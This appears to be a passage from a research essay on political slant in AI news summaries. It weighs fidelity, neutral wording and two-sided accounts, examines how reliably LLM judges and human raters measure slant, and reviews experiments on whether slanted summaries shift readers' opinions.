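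Neutral wording is a limited standard because it reveals little about the choice of facts and depends on who writes the neutral version. If the AllSides writers had used "mandate" or "destroy", the program would have ignored those words in everyone else's summaries too. Lee and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee an unbiased text, so they combine several viewpoints and recommend showing the summary with its sources.

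*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs (2025)* tries to get beyond vocabulary by guiding the neutral summary with a map of how the events in the articles are related. The map mostly captures relations that the text states outright, so it would miss much of the framing in the Ashby example, where the sentence before the rent figure determined whether it read as a reason for the vote or as more bad news.

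### A separate account for each side

A summariser could also write two partisan summaries instead of a single fair one. In a real political dispute, the disagreement is much of the news, and blending the two sides can produce a paragraph that neither would recognise as its own view. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, add that people often misunderstand what their opponents believe. An accurate account of the other side's case might correct this.

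Their dataset, PoliSum, comes from The Flip Side, a publication that collects left-wing and right-wing commentary on American controversies and sums up each side in a sentence. Deas and McKeown gave 11 models about ten mixed, unlabelled opinion passages on each of 907 topics and asked for a one-sentence summary of each side. Political science students thought GPT-4o captured each side's stance and reasoning better than The Flip Side's own summaries, though it had an advantage because its sentences were about twice as long.

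Deas and McKeown nevertheless concluded that every model struggled to stay faithful to the intended side. Part of their evidence is an automatic score that looks unreliable. In summaries on the testimony of William Barr, Trump's attorney general, one model's left-wing version scored 0.8 out of 100 and its right-wing version 94.4, although neither had a noticeable error. Their stronger evidence is that all the models drew most heavily on whichever passage came first, so a summary could easily present one commentator's argument as the view of the whole left or right.

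A follow-up study used human readers to count what went missing. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, divide each side's case into key points and define

coverage = key points included / all of that side's key points

faithfulness = key points included / all points in the summary.

If the opponents in Ashby have four points, and a summary of their case includes two of them plus one they never made, its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5 and its faithfulness is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The best method, which trained a small Llama model on its own highest-scoring summaries, averaged 0.437 for coverage and 0.724 for faithfulness. On average, its summaries left out more than half of each side's points, and more than a quarter of the points they included were ones that side never made. Larger models would presumably do better, but even they can't fit five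 arguments into one sentence.

Separate accounts also make politics look more divided than it is. Deas and McKeown acknowledge that left and right don't cover the full range of opinion, and their dataset leaves out topics without paired summaries, mostly ones on which the parties largely agreed. The two accounts may also address different questions. On the 2023 Hollywood strike, The Flip Side summarized the left as saying that artificial intelligence threatened workers' jobs, and the right as saying that Hollywood's troubles came from embracing left-wing politics. Readers learn what each side wanted to talk about, but not what conservatives thought of the strikers' demands.

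### Where the standards conflict

Take again the Ashby reporter who likes the wage increase and puts three of the supporters' facts first. A summary that keeps the reporter's point of view might be:

> About 31,000 Ashby workers will get a raise after the city council voted 7–4 to lift the minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. Rents have risen 24% since the last increase. Restaurant employment grew in a neighbouring city after a similar change.

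A neutral summary might be:

> The Ashby city council voted 7–4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. About 31,000 workers will get a raise. The city's budget office forecasts a loss of 1,200 jobs within three years.

A summary with separate accounts might be:

> The Ashby city council voted 7–4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. Supporters say that 31,000 workers will get a raise and that rents have risen 24%. Opponents say that the city will lose 1,200 jobs and that a packaging plant plans to leave.

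The neutral version misrepresents the article because it makes the job forecast one of only two facts, while the reporter put it well down the page. The version that keeps the reporter's view has no loaded words, so it might do well on a test of wording, but someone who read only that version wouldn't know that anybody expected job losses.

Giving each side a separate account causes a different problem. Both sides get equal treatment, but the reader can no longer tell facts from arguments. Nobody in Ashby disputes that 31,000 workers will get a raise, yet the summary presents this as something that supporters "say". It treats the budget office's forecast the same way, which makes the forecast sound like a campaign slogan.

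The conflict gets worse when a summary draws on several articles. *When Bigger Isn't Better* scores such summaries on five measures of fairness, two of which conflict unless the sources are evenly mixed. One measures whether left, centre and right content have equal shares of the summary, and the other whether their shares match those in the sources. If six of ten articles come from left-leaning outlets, two from centrist ones and two from right-leaning ones, a summary that matches them is 60% left, 20% centre and 20% right. It scores perfectly on the second measure but has a gap of 40 percentage points on the first. Splitting the summary into thirds closes that gap but gives right-leaning articles more weight than their share of the sources.

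Two of the other measures also bring neutral wording into conflict with fidelity. One gives higher scores for neutral sentences, and the other for keeping the sources' attitude toward the people they mention. If every article condemns a corrupt mayor, no summary can do well on both. None of the three model families in the study scored consistently high on all five measures, and it is hard to see how one could.

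### Opinion pieces and reports

Much of the conflict goes away once we ask what kind of article the program is summarising. An opinion column exists to make an argument, so a summary that softens the argument is inaccurate, just as a summary of a football report would be if it changed the score. The summary doesn't have to adopt the column's tone. Even when the column is furious, the summary can report its argument calmly, mainly by attributing it, as in "The author argues that the wage increase will wreck small businesses."

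A straight news report is supposed to describe an event without arguing about it. Few readers of a report on the Ashby vote want to know how the reporter feels about it. If the report calls the increase a "mandate", a summary can drop the word without losing anything those readers wanted. Neutral wording is the better standard for summarizing such reports, as long as the summary keeps their findings, including the damning ones.

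In their browser audit, Xia and colleagues measured whether a text foregrounded the author's opinions or human-interest details over facts, which they call personal tone. Among articles with a personal tone, 72.7% got a less personal summary, and the researchers count this as better writing. That is probably right for reports, but a less personal summary of a column may have removed the author's voice. Xia and colleagues don't give separate results for columns and reports, so we can't tell how much of this change helped readers and how much was a mistake.

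Separate accounts suit a third situation, in which a reader wants to understand a dispute rather than any one article. These accounts need several sources, because a single partisan column is a poor guide to what the other side thinks.

Some articles don't fit these categories. "News analysis" mixes reporting with the writer's judgement, and many partisan outlets print opinion in the style of a report. A summariser could still mark which sentences are the author's views, and it would make fewer mistakes than one that treats every article alike.

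### False balance

Treating both sides equally can mislead if the evidence mostly favours one of them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements (2026)* defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or clear evidence for one side. Its example is a writer who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thinks it is fine for others to keep questioning it. Presenting both sides makes sense for opinions and interpretations, but Obama's birthplace is a matter of fact. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training (2026)* adds that false balance always helps the fringe view.

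Summaries that give each side a separate account are the most prone to false balance. Given coverage of Trump's claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating pets, a program that must write one sentence for each side could easily report that the right says they were and the left says they weren't. Scoring summaries on neutral wording could also discourage corrections. Lee and colleagues' score would probably penalise a summary for calling the claim false, because "false" is a negative word, unless the AllSides roundup had also called it false. A summary that is faithful to its article keeps any correction the article makes, but it also keeps any false balance.

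The remedy is often to report the proportions. Suppose ten economists had each studied wage increases like Ashby's, and nine had found few job losses. "Economists disagree about the effect on jobs" would be true but badly misleading. "Nine of ten studies found few job losses" is just as short and much more informative.

This only works for the factual part of a dispute. Even if everyone in Ashby accepted the forecast of 1,200 lost jobs, they could still disagree about whether 31,000 raises were worth that loss, and more studies would not make either answer a fringe view. Deciding when a question is settled also takes judgment, and a model that leans left might be quicker to find a consensus against conservative claims than against liberal ones. A summariser should therefore need strong evidence before it treats one side of a live political dispute as settled.

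Even where balance is right, mentioning both sides doesn't guarantee it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses (2026)* measured how much emphasis eight models gave each argument when writing about 28 contested topics. All eight emphasised socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments more, whether judged by which arguments they included, put first or developed at greatest length. These were answers to questions, so the lean may be smaller in summaries. But a summary is unbalanced in the same way if it gives a policy's supporters two detailed sentences and its opponents a closing clause.

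### Whether neutrality is possible

Some researchers think no summary could be fully neutral by any standard. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can achieve it, partly because the ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares. Taking a moderate position isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also political, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because we can't foresee all the consequences of its answers or be sure of its makers' intentions. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and because their output is partly random, even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes favour one side.

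What counts as neutral also varies from place to place. *Clash of Languages (2026)* tested 11 models in several languages and found that the neutral point on its scale moved by 0.284 when the prompt's language changed, but by only 0.085 when the model changed.

These arguments rule out only perfection, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Perfect accuracy is also impossible, but that doesn't make accuracy scores pointless. The argument about the middle also seems weaker for summaries than for opinions. A chatbot that recommends a minimum wage of $16.50 is taking a moderate position, but a summary can report that the council voted 7–4 for $18 without taking one.

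Fisher and colleagues don't want to give up on neutrality either. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Several apply directly to summaries. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints, which is roughly what separate accounts do, informs people well, but it makes summaries long, risks false balance and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling a text's slant lets readers judge for themselves, but the slant can still persuade them. Refusing to answer avoids taking sides, unless the system refuses one side more than the other, as the browsers may have done by refusing to summarise Breitbart.

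The most useful of the eight for summaries is what they call uniform neutrality, which means treating like cases alike. If *M* is the system, *x* is the request, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background details that shouldn't matter, then

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*).

In Ashby, *K* and *L* could be two outlet names on the same article. A tester could also use two mirror-image articles, one for the wage increase and one against it, and check whether the summariser softens both equally. This test doesn't require locating the political centre, and a Democrat and a Republican could agree on it in advance. Edge seems to fail it, since it softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, although real articles are never exact mirror images. The test isn't sufficient by itself, because a program that distorted both sides equally would pass.

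### What readers expect

The dispute between the standards is partly about what readers think a summary is. The case for fidelity assumes that people who click a summary button expect a shorter version of the article, while the case for neutral wording is stronger if they expect the news. Researchers could test what readers expect, and the answer may differ between opinion columns and news reports.

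Existing surveys mostly ask what people do with AI. The Digital News Report, which covers 45 markets, found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 34% get summaries and 33% check whether a source is reliable, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Someone checking a source's reliability needs to see its slant, so a summary that softens it would serve them badly. But the figures don't show what people who get summaries think a summary is.

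An experiment could test whether softened summaries mislead readers. Researchers could show people a summary of a partisan column, ask how strongly they think the author feels and what the author concluded, and then let them read the original. If most readers of a softened summary got the author's view wrong and felt misled when they saw the column, that would be strong evidence for keeping summaries faithful. If they had guessed that the original was angrier and were glad to be spared it, the objection to softening would be much weaker. The researchers should repeat the test with news reports, and with Democrats and Republicans reading both sides' articles.

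Expectations can't settle everything, though. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so a summariser that gave everyone what they wanted might slant the news differently for each reader. People could disagree about whether it should do that, whether each side deserves an equal share of a summary or a share in proportion to its coverage, and whether calmer news is worth some loss of warranted alarm. These are questions about values, so people could answer them differently even if they agreed on every fact about how readers use summaries.

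If a browser clearly labeled its summaries, with separate buttons for "what this author argues" and "what happened", readers could choose which they wanted, and a softened summary of an opinion column would mislead fewer people. The browser company would still have to choose which version appears first, and most readers would probably never press the other button.

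## Whether slant in summaries can be measured reliably

Even if everyone agreed on what a summary of the Ashby article should preserve, somebody would have to check whether a summariser had preserved it, and repeat this for thousands of other articles. Paying people to read that much is expensive, so most recent studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels the slant of a text. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, the study's conclusion will contain it too.

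### Nine models and one judge

Kennedy and colleagues tested models both as judges and as writers. They first asked nine models to label 12,000 political news articles as left, centre or right. The correct answers came from AllSides, and each label applied to a third of the articles, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right most often, at 48%. The commercial models all answered "centre" too often.

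Each model then wrote four summaries of each of 1,000 other articles. The instructions asked for a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary, each about 75 words long. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models that wrote summaries, labelled all of them, including its own, without reading the articles.

| Model | Articles labelled correctly | Left summaries judged left | Centrist summaries judged centre | Right summaries judged right |
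|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 25% | 91% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40% | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Phi 4 mini | 35% | 17% | 91% | 10% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34% | 72% | 94% | 17% |

Grok 4 was by far the best at writing partisan summaries on request, especially right-leaning ones, where no other model passed 61%. All nine models did worse with the right-leaning instruction than with the left-leaning one, and the four small open models (Llama, Qwen, Phi and Ministral) could hardly do it. When a partisan summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it "centre" and rarely put it on the opposite side, which Kennedy and colleagues call center-defaulting.

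The faithful summaries also scored badly. Gemini's label matched the one AllSides had given the article in only 38% to 44% of cases, depending on the writer.

### The judge's share of the blame

Gemini matched AllSides' ratings on only about 47% of the full articles. (Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.205, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.205 = 0.47.) Even if a model had copied each article word for word, Gemini would still have matched AllSides less than half the time. The faithful summaries scored only three to nine points below this realistic maximum. Most of the models' apparent failure to preserve the slant of more than half the articles is therefore due to Gemini's errors as the judge, or to a mismatch between Gemini and AllSides.

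The high scores for centrist summaries don't show much either, because a judge that answered "centre" every time would give every model 100% on centrist summaries, 33% on faithful summaries, and 0% on left and right summaries.

Gemini, the judge, recognised 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, so it can detect slant when the slant is obvious. It recognised only 7% of Qwen's attempts at right-leaning summaries, probably because Qwen failed to produce the slant. Scores in between are harder to interpret. Gemini recognised 61% of Claude's right-leaning summaries, and the other 39% could have had too little slant or slant too subtle for Gemini to detect.

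It is also unclear from the scores why right-leaning summaries did worse. The models may be poor at conservative framing, or Gemini may have a higher threshold for labeling a summary "right" than "left". Having conservative and liberal journalists write some of the summaries would help to separate these explanations. If Gemini failed to identify the slant of the conservatives' summaries more often than the liberals', its judging would be at least part of the problem.

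Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models retreat to the centre. That is plausible for a cautious commercial chatbot, but they didn't compare any model before and after such training. The models that retreated most were also small, so they may instead have had trouble following the instruction.

Using a different model as the judge might not help much. Except for DeepSeek, the commercial models mostly agreed with one another about the 12,000 articles, even though they were wrong about half of them. If GPT-5 gives an article the same label as Gemini, both may be wrong.

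### Why other judges look better

Some researchers report far better results. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o scored 250 segments of American television news for partisanship. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores of three trained research assistants, where 1 would be perfect. The Media Bias Detector, which Haider and colleagues built to track large news sites, also uses GPT-4o. It rates how closely an article aligns with Democrats or Republicans on a scale from −5 to 5. On 50 articles, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of three doctoral students, slightly above the students' correlation with one another (0.756).

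The results aren't always this good. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a panel of three LLM judges reached only 0.626 against human ratings of 100 chatbot answers, although the researchers deliberately drew the answers from the condition where the judges disagreed most.

How well a judge appears to measure slant depends heavily on the texts used to test it. Haider and colleagues picked their 50 articles to cover the whole scale evenly, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, and almost anyone can tell those extremes apart. Most news is near the middle, and a summary usually shifts it only a little. A high correlation across the whole scale doesn't show that a judge can detect such a small shift, and neither does the browser audit's check of GPT-5.2, which covered only 25 articles.

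Standards for classifying slant also differ. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, tested models on 9,830 articles labelled by AllSides' experts. GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 score, which averages performance across the three labels and has a maximum of 100, was 50 with no special training and 72 after training on AllSides' labels. The low scores in Kennedy and colleagues' study may therefore come partly from models that can detect slant but classify it by different standards from those AllSides uses.

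More worryingly, Chatterjee also found that sentiment towards Donald Trump affects models' labels more than people's. Articles that are warmer towards him tend to get labels further to the right. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, the labels moved right between the 25th and 75th percentiles of warmth by 0.135 when AllSides' experts assigned them, 0.255 for untrained GPT-4o mini and 0.316 for Llama 3.3. Training GPT-4o mini on AllSides' labels reduced its shift to 0.158. The human estimate is shaky because its margin of error just includes zero, but untrained models exaggerated the effect of sentiment for other partisan topics too.

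If LLM judges depend this heavily on praise and blame, they will overstate how much summaries soften slant. Dropping a few warm words about Trump could shift a summary's rating to "centre" even if a human reader thought it had hardly changed. The judge could also give too little weight to which facts the summary kept.

### Consistent and still wrong

A judge can be very consistent without being right. When Haider and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same 50 articles, the correlation between runs was 0.99, and 35 articles got the same rating every time. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of consistency, which is reliability in the narrow sense, from validity, which means measuring what you intended to measure.

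One study compared how well language models and human coders found frames, in Entman's sense, in American news about the 2022 mpox outbreak, using 3,314 articles. Human coders consistently did better than the large models, and smaller, older language models sometimes did too. But human coders can also find "coder frames", which come from their own first impressions and not from the news.

Averaging ratings over thousands of articles cancels out random mistakes, but not consistent bias. When Haider and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's ratings over all of an outlet's articles, the order of the outlets closely matched earlier rankings based on readers' habits and human labels. But if a judge always has a higher threshold for answering "right" than "left", adding more articles won't correct the bias. Haider and colleagues say they can't rule out a bias like this in either GPT-4o or their human raters.

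They also avoid giving any article a bias score. To call an article biased, you need to know what an unbiased one would contain. People who disagree about politics will disagree about that, though they may still agree that the article helps Republicans. Summaries are easier in this respect because they can be compared with the source article.

### Labels that belong to the outlet

Researchers can avoid judging individual articles by giving each one the rating of the outlet that published it. This saves work, but it creates a false impression that summarisers soften slant. Suppose Fox News publishes a dry, balanced report on the Ashby vote. The report will be labelled "right" because of its outlet, and an accurate summary will read as neutral, so the researchers will record that the summariser moved a right-wing article to the centre.

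Labelling articles by their outlet's slant would often mislabel them. The five right-leaning outlets in the browser audit supplied at least 3,777 articles, but GPT-5.2 labelled only 2,477 articles from all 15 outlets as right-leaning. If those labels are roughly correct, at least a third of the articles from right-leaning outlets didn't lean right. Haider and colleagues similarly found that the *New York Times* leaned left on the environment but was fairly neutral on technology. The *Wall Street Journal*, which many people consider conservative, was the most neutral of their ten outlets, probably because it publishes so much business news.

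Kennedy and colleagues' results probably don't have this problem. Chatterjee explains that AllSides rates individual articles as well as outlets, and the collection Kennedy and colleagues used seems to include the article ratings.

### Short texts

A summary gives a judge less evidence of slant than a full article does. A 1,000-word article might contain a dozen hints of its author's politics, while a 75-word summary might contain one. A judge that needs two or three hints before answering "left" or "right" will rate the summary neutral, even if it leans as strongly as the article.

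Suppose a program summarises 100 slanted articles and keeps the slant every time. If the judge detects slant in 80 of the articles but only 60 of the summaries, the number of slanted texts appears to fall by a quarter, although the program hasn't softened anything.

Haider and colleagues don't rate the political lean of single sentences because such ratings seem unreliable. They do rate headlines, but they tell the model the article's topic first. The headlines leaned more Republican than their articles. Haider and colleagues argue that length can't explain this, since the headlines' tone (how positive or negative they were) didn't shift in the same way. This argument isn't conclusive, because a short text might obscure political lean and tone to different degrees.

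Length probably doesn't explain all of the softening in the browser audit. Comet's summaries were also much shorter than the articles, yet GPT-5.2 labelled them neutral almost as often as it did the articles. A judge that missed slant in short texts should also miss it on both sides. But Edge softened far more right-leaning articles than Chrome did, and only slightly more left-leaning ones. The comparison between browsers is therefore more reliable than the overall softening rate, which could be several percentage points too high.

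### What the summary leaves out

The worst problem, as with GPT-5.2 in the browser audit, is that a judge can't detect an omission by reading only the summary. A judge would probably answer "centre" for an Ashby summary that reported the vote in plain words, followed by the job losses, the packaging plant and the price rises.

Journalists have found serious omissions in real chatbots' answers about the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reporters checked these answers against their own broadcasters' coverage. Microsoft's Copilot used a Czech Radio article about a debate between two opposing views and gave only one of them. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Its source had said that scientists had enough information to investigate only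 29 of the 219, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's numbers were correct, but omitting the 29 changed the share from 86% to 11%, an error that only someone who had read the source would notice.

### Counting facts in Ashby

The obvious remedy is to start from the source article. A researcher lists its facts, marks which side each one helps, and checks which of them the summary kept. In Ashby,

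coverage gap = (supporters' facts kept / supporters' facts in the article) − (opponents' facts kept / opponents' facts in the article).

A positive gap favours the supporters and a negative one favours the opponents.

| Summary | Supporters' facts kept | Opponents' facts kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises, rents, job losses | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.25 |
| Job losses, packaging plant, raises | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.25 |
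| Job losses, packaging plant, price rises | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.75 |

The third summary is the plain-spoken one that a judge would probably call neutral, and it has the worst score.

Dividing each side's number of facts in the summary by its number in the article accounts for slant in the article itself. If the article had five facts for the supporters and three for the opponents, a summary with two of the five and one of the three would score 0.40 − 0.33 = +0.07. The score is close to zero because the summary roughly kept the article's balance. A judge who read only the summary would see two facts against one and might attribute the imbalance to the program.

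As with the simple count of facts, the gap is informative only when averaged over many articles. If a program picked facts at random from 100 articles like this one, its average gap would fall between about −0.07 and +0.07 in 95% of tests. With 1,000 articles, the range would be about ±0.02. Detecting a small lean therefore requires many articles, and somebody has to list the facts in all of them.

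The Media Bias Detector already lets researchers see which widely reported facts a news outlet left out. It groups articles about the same event, picks out the sentences that GPT-4o labels as factual, and clusters the ones that say nearly the same thing. The largest clusters represent the facts that most outlets reported. The same method could show which facts a summariser drops, but it doesn't show which side a fact helps. Haider and colleagues' published checks also cover only the grouping of articles into events, not the grouping of sentences into facts.

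### The judgement that remains

Counting facts is less objective than it looks, because it depends on decisions such as what counts as a single fact. "31,000 workers will get a raise" could be one fact or two (workers will get a raise, and there are 31,000 of them). If it is two, the supporters have five facts in the article, and the summary with raises, rents and job losses keeps three of them. The summary's gap then rises from +0.25 to +0.35, even though its text is the same.

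Someone also has to decide which side each fact helps. The council's refusal to exempt small firms is on the opponents' list because it sounds harsh on shopkeepers, but a union might welcome it because more workers get the raise. Raters from both parties could mark each fact separately, and the main analysis could use only the facts they agree on.

The hardest part is deciding how important each fact is. The formula weights every fact equally, but the two sides would each weight them differently. Publishing the result under several sets of weights may be the most that researchers can do. A finding that a summariser favours Democrats is solid if it holds under every set, but not if the direction changes with the weights.

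The measure also ignores order and wording, so it has to be used alongside a judge. It assumes one side's view in the dispute about fairness, and would give the earlier Ashby summary that kept the reporter's point of view a gap of +0.75.

### Asking readers and journalists

Researchers can also measure slant by asking people to judge it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, without naming the models, and asked them to compare the slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people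 saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The result is impressive mainly because the parties agreed. Readers often call an article biased because they disagree with it, so complaints from Republicans alone would have been easy to dismiss. Comparing two answers is also easier than placing one on a scale.

But these were answers to political questions, and the lean may be smaller in summaries, a caveat that also applies to other studies of chatbots' opinions. Readers who haven't seen the article are also no better than an LLM judge at spotting an omission. They would have to read the article first, which makes the work much slower.

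The 271 journalists in the EBU and BBC study, from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, had that advantage. They rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One criterion was editorialisation, which means adding words that imply a view or value judgement not in the source. For example, Perplexity wrote that Trump had calculated his tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", although neither of the German reports it cited described the formula that way.

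Of the 2,221 answers that drew on the broadcasters' own reporting, 141 (6%) had a significant problem with added opinion. The rate was 11% for Gemini, 7% for Perplexity, 4% for ChatGPT and 3% for Copilot. Copilot did worst on missing context, with significant problems in 23% of its answers against 14% overall. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. Measuring only added opinion would have made Copilot seem the best of the four.

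The share of answers that journalists marked for editorialisation ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 15% at another. With about 100 relevant answers per broadcaster, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 1% to 11%, so some of the variation probably comes from differences in language or in how strictly journalists judged. Project teams also checked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, which would catch false alarms better than missed problems.

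The study's main limitation for measuring political slant is that nobody recorded which side an added opinion helped, so the 6% could be mostly left-wing, mostly right-wing or neither. The study also covers answers to questions, mostly outside the United States, from free products as they were in May and June 2025. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Repeating the study would be slow, because checking a single answer could take several hours, but asking reviewers which side each added opinion helped would add almost no work.

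### A study that could settle it

A better study would combine these methods, starting with a set of human summaries of the same length as the AI ones, which most of the research lacks. Journalists would summarise the same articles with the same instruction and word limit. Half would be Democrats and half Republicans, so that their own politics roughly cancelled out.

These summaries would deal with the length problem. Suppose that, on a scale where positive numbers mean right-leaning, a judge rates an article at 2.0, the average human summary at 1.4 and the AI summary at 1.1. The AI summary scores 0.9 lower than the article, but the average human summary also scores 0.6 lower, either because the judge misses slant in short texts or because any summary loses some. The model accounts for only the remaining 0.3.

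Raters from both parties would then read each article with its summaries, without knowing who or what had written them. They shouldn't see an LLM judge's label or explanation first, because a rater who has just read a persuasive explanation is no longer an independent check. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied how AI-generated labels and explanations affect people's judgements of a news article's ideology. If there are too many summaries for people to read, an LLM judge could label the rest, with a correction based on the human labels, as Pastorino and Moosavi did for framing. The human labels would have to cover summaries by people as well as by models, in case the judge makes different mistakes on each.

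Before anyone generated a summary, the researchers would list the facts in every article and the raters would mark which side each fact helps, so that nobody could adjust the list to suit the result. The researchers would also report results for columns and news reports separately, though people won't always agree which is which. The doctoral students who checked the Media Bias Detector had a kappa of only 0.518 when sorting articles into reports, analysis and opinion.

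Finally, each model would summarise every article at least ten times, because a single summary could leave out the packaging plant by chance. If all ten leave it out, the omission is systematic, and the next step is to check whether the model also regularly omits facts that help the other side.

The three views predict different results. If AI summaries favour Democrats, they should keep a larger share of Democratic-friendly facts than the human summaries do, whichever outlet published the article. If they move news towards the centre, raters from both parties should place them closer to the middle than human summaries of the same length, and they should keep more equal shares of the two sides' facts. If slant comes from the source article and from shortening it, the AI and human summaries should lean the same way by about the same amount.

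## Whether slanted summaries change readers' opinions

Even if a browser's summaries always lean one way, they might not change readers' opinions. People already have opinions, hear news from other sources, and forget much of what they read. To find out whether the slant matters, researchers have to show people different texts and ask them what they think. Political scientists ran such experiments on emphasis framing long before AI summaries existed.

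### Older experiments on framing

In the best-known experiment, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997, *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*) showed students one of two local television reports on the Ku Klux Klan rally that Druckman uses as an example. One report treated the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. Students who watched the free-speech report were more tolerant of the Klan.

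The reports seem to have worked by changing how much weight the students gave to public order, not by convincing them that it matters, since nearly everyone already thinks it does. A summary of the Ashby vote that opens with the job losses could work the same way on readers who already care about both pay and jobs.

A few words can be enough to change the opinions people express. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. But people who heard both considerations tended to take the side that fitted their own values.

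In real politics, each side gets to answer the other. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it, and that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) found that the effect of an early message often fades, so people who hear the two sides at different times may give too much weight to the latest one.

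These results suggest that a slanted summary has most influence on someone who reads nothing else about the subject, and that including the other side's strongest fact is an easy way to reduce that influence. Both of the original Ashby summaries did this, so they would probably change readers' opinions less than a summary that left out either the raises or the job losses.

### Experiments with AI summaries

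The experiment closest to a test of default news summaries used history instead of news. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, while others read GPT-4o's default summaries or versions it wrote from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. All the texts were factually accurate.

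Everyone then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia text, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Compared with the Wikipedia text, GPT-4o's default summaries therefore moved readers about half as far to the left as the summaries it wrote to be liberal.

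This is the best evidence that an accurate default summary can change opinions, but it is fragile. The margin of error around the default summaries' effect almost reaches zero, and each group had 478 people if the four were equal in size. The effect was also not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. GPT-4o seems to have written as a "historian and teacher" from its training rather than by shortening the Wikipedia text, so the two accounts could differ in their facts as well as their framing.

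Both events were also left-wing protests, so any sympathetic account of them might push readers to the left. Shu and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to other kinds of event, including anti-union protests, but they didn't test how readers reacted to those summaries.

Summaries in search results can have a larger effect when they are openly one-sided. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. The pages had either no AI summary, one that stressed benefits, or one that stressed harms. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), so readers of the two opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

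The summaries had less effect on support for policies. The harm summaries shifted it by 0.23 standard deviations, but the benefit summaries had no significant effect. The harm summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle, and the benefit summaries had the most effect on people who knew little about the topic. If people who know less about a political topic are also easier to persuade, a slanted summary of a local zoning dispute should be more persuasive than one about abortion.

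A summary can also mislead readers about what other people think. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. When an AI tool showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further towards the majority than when they read only the comments. Written summaries of the discussion instead made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

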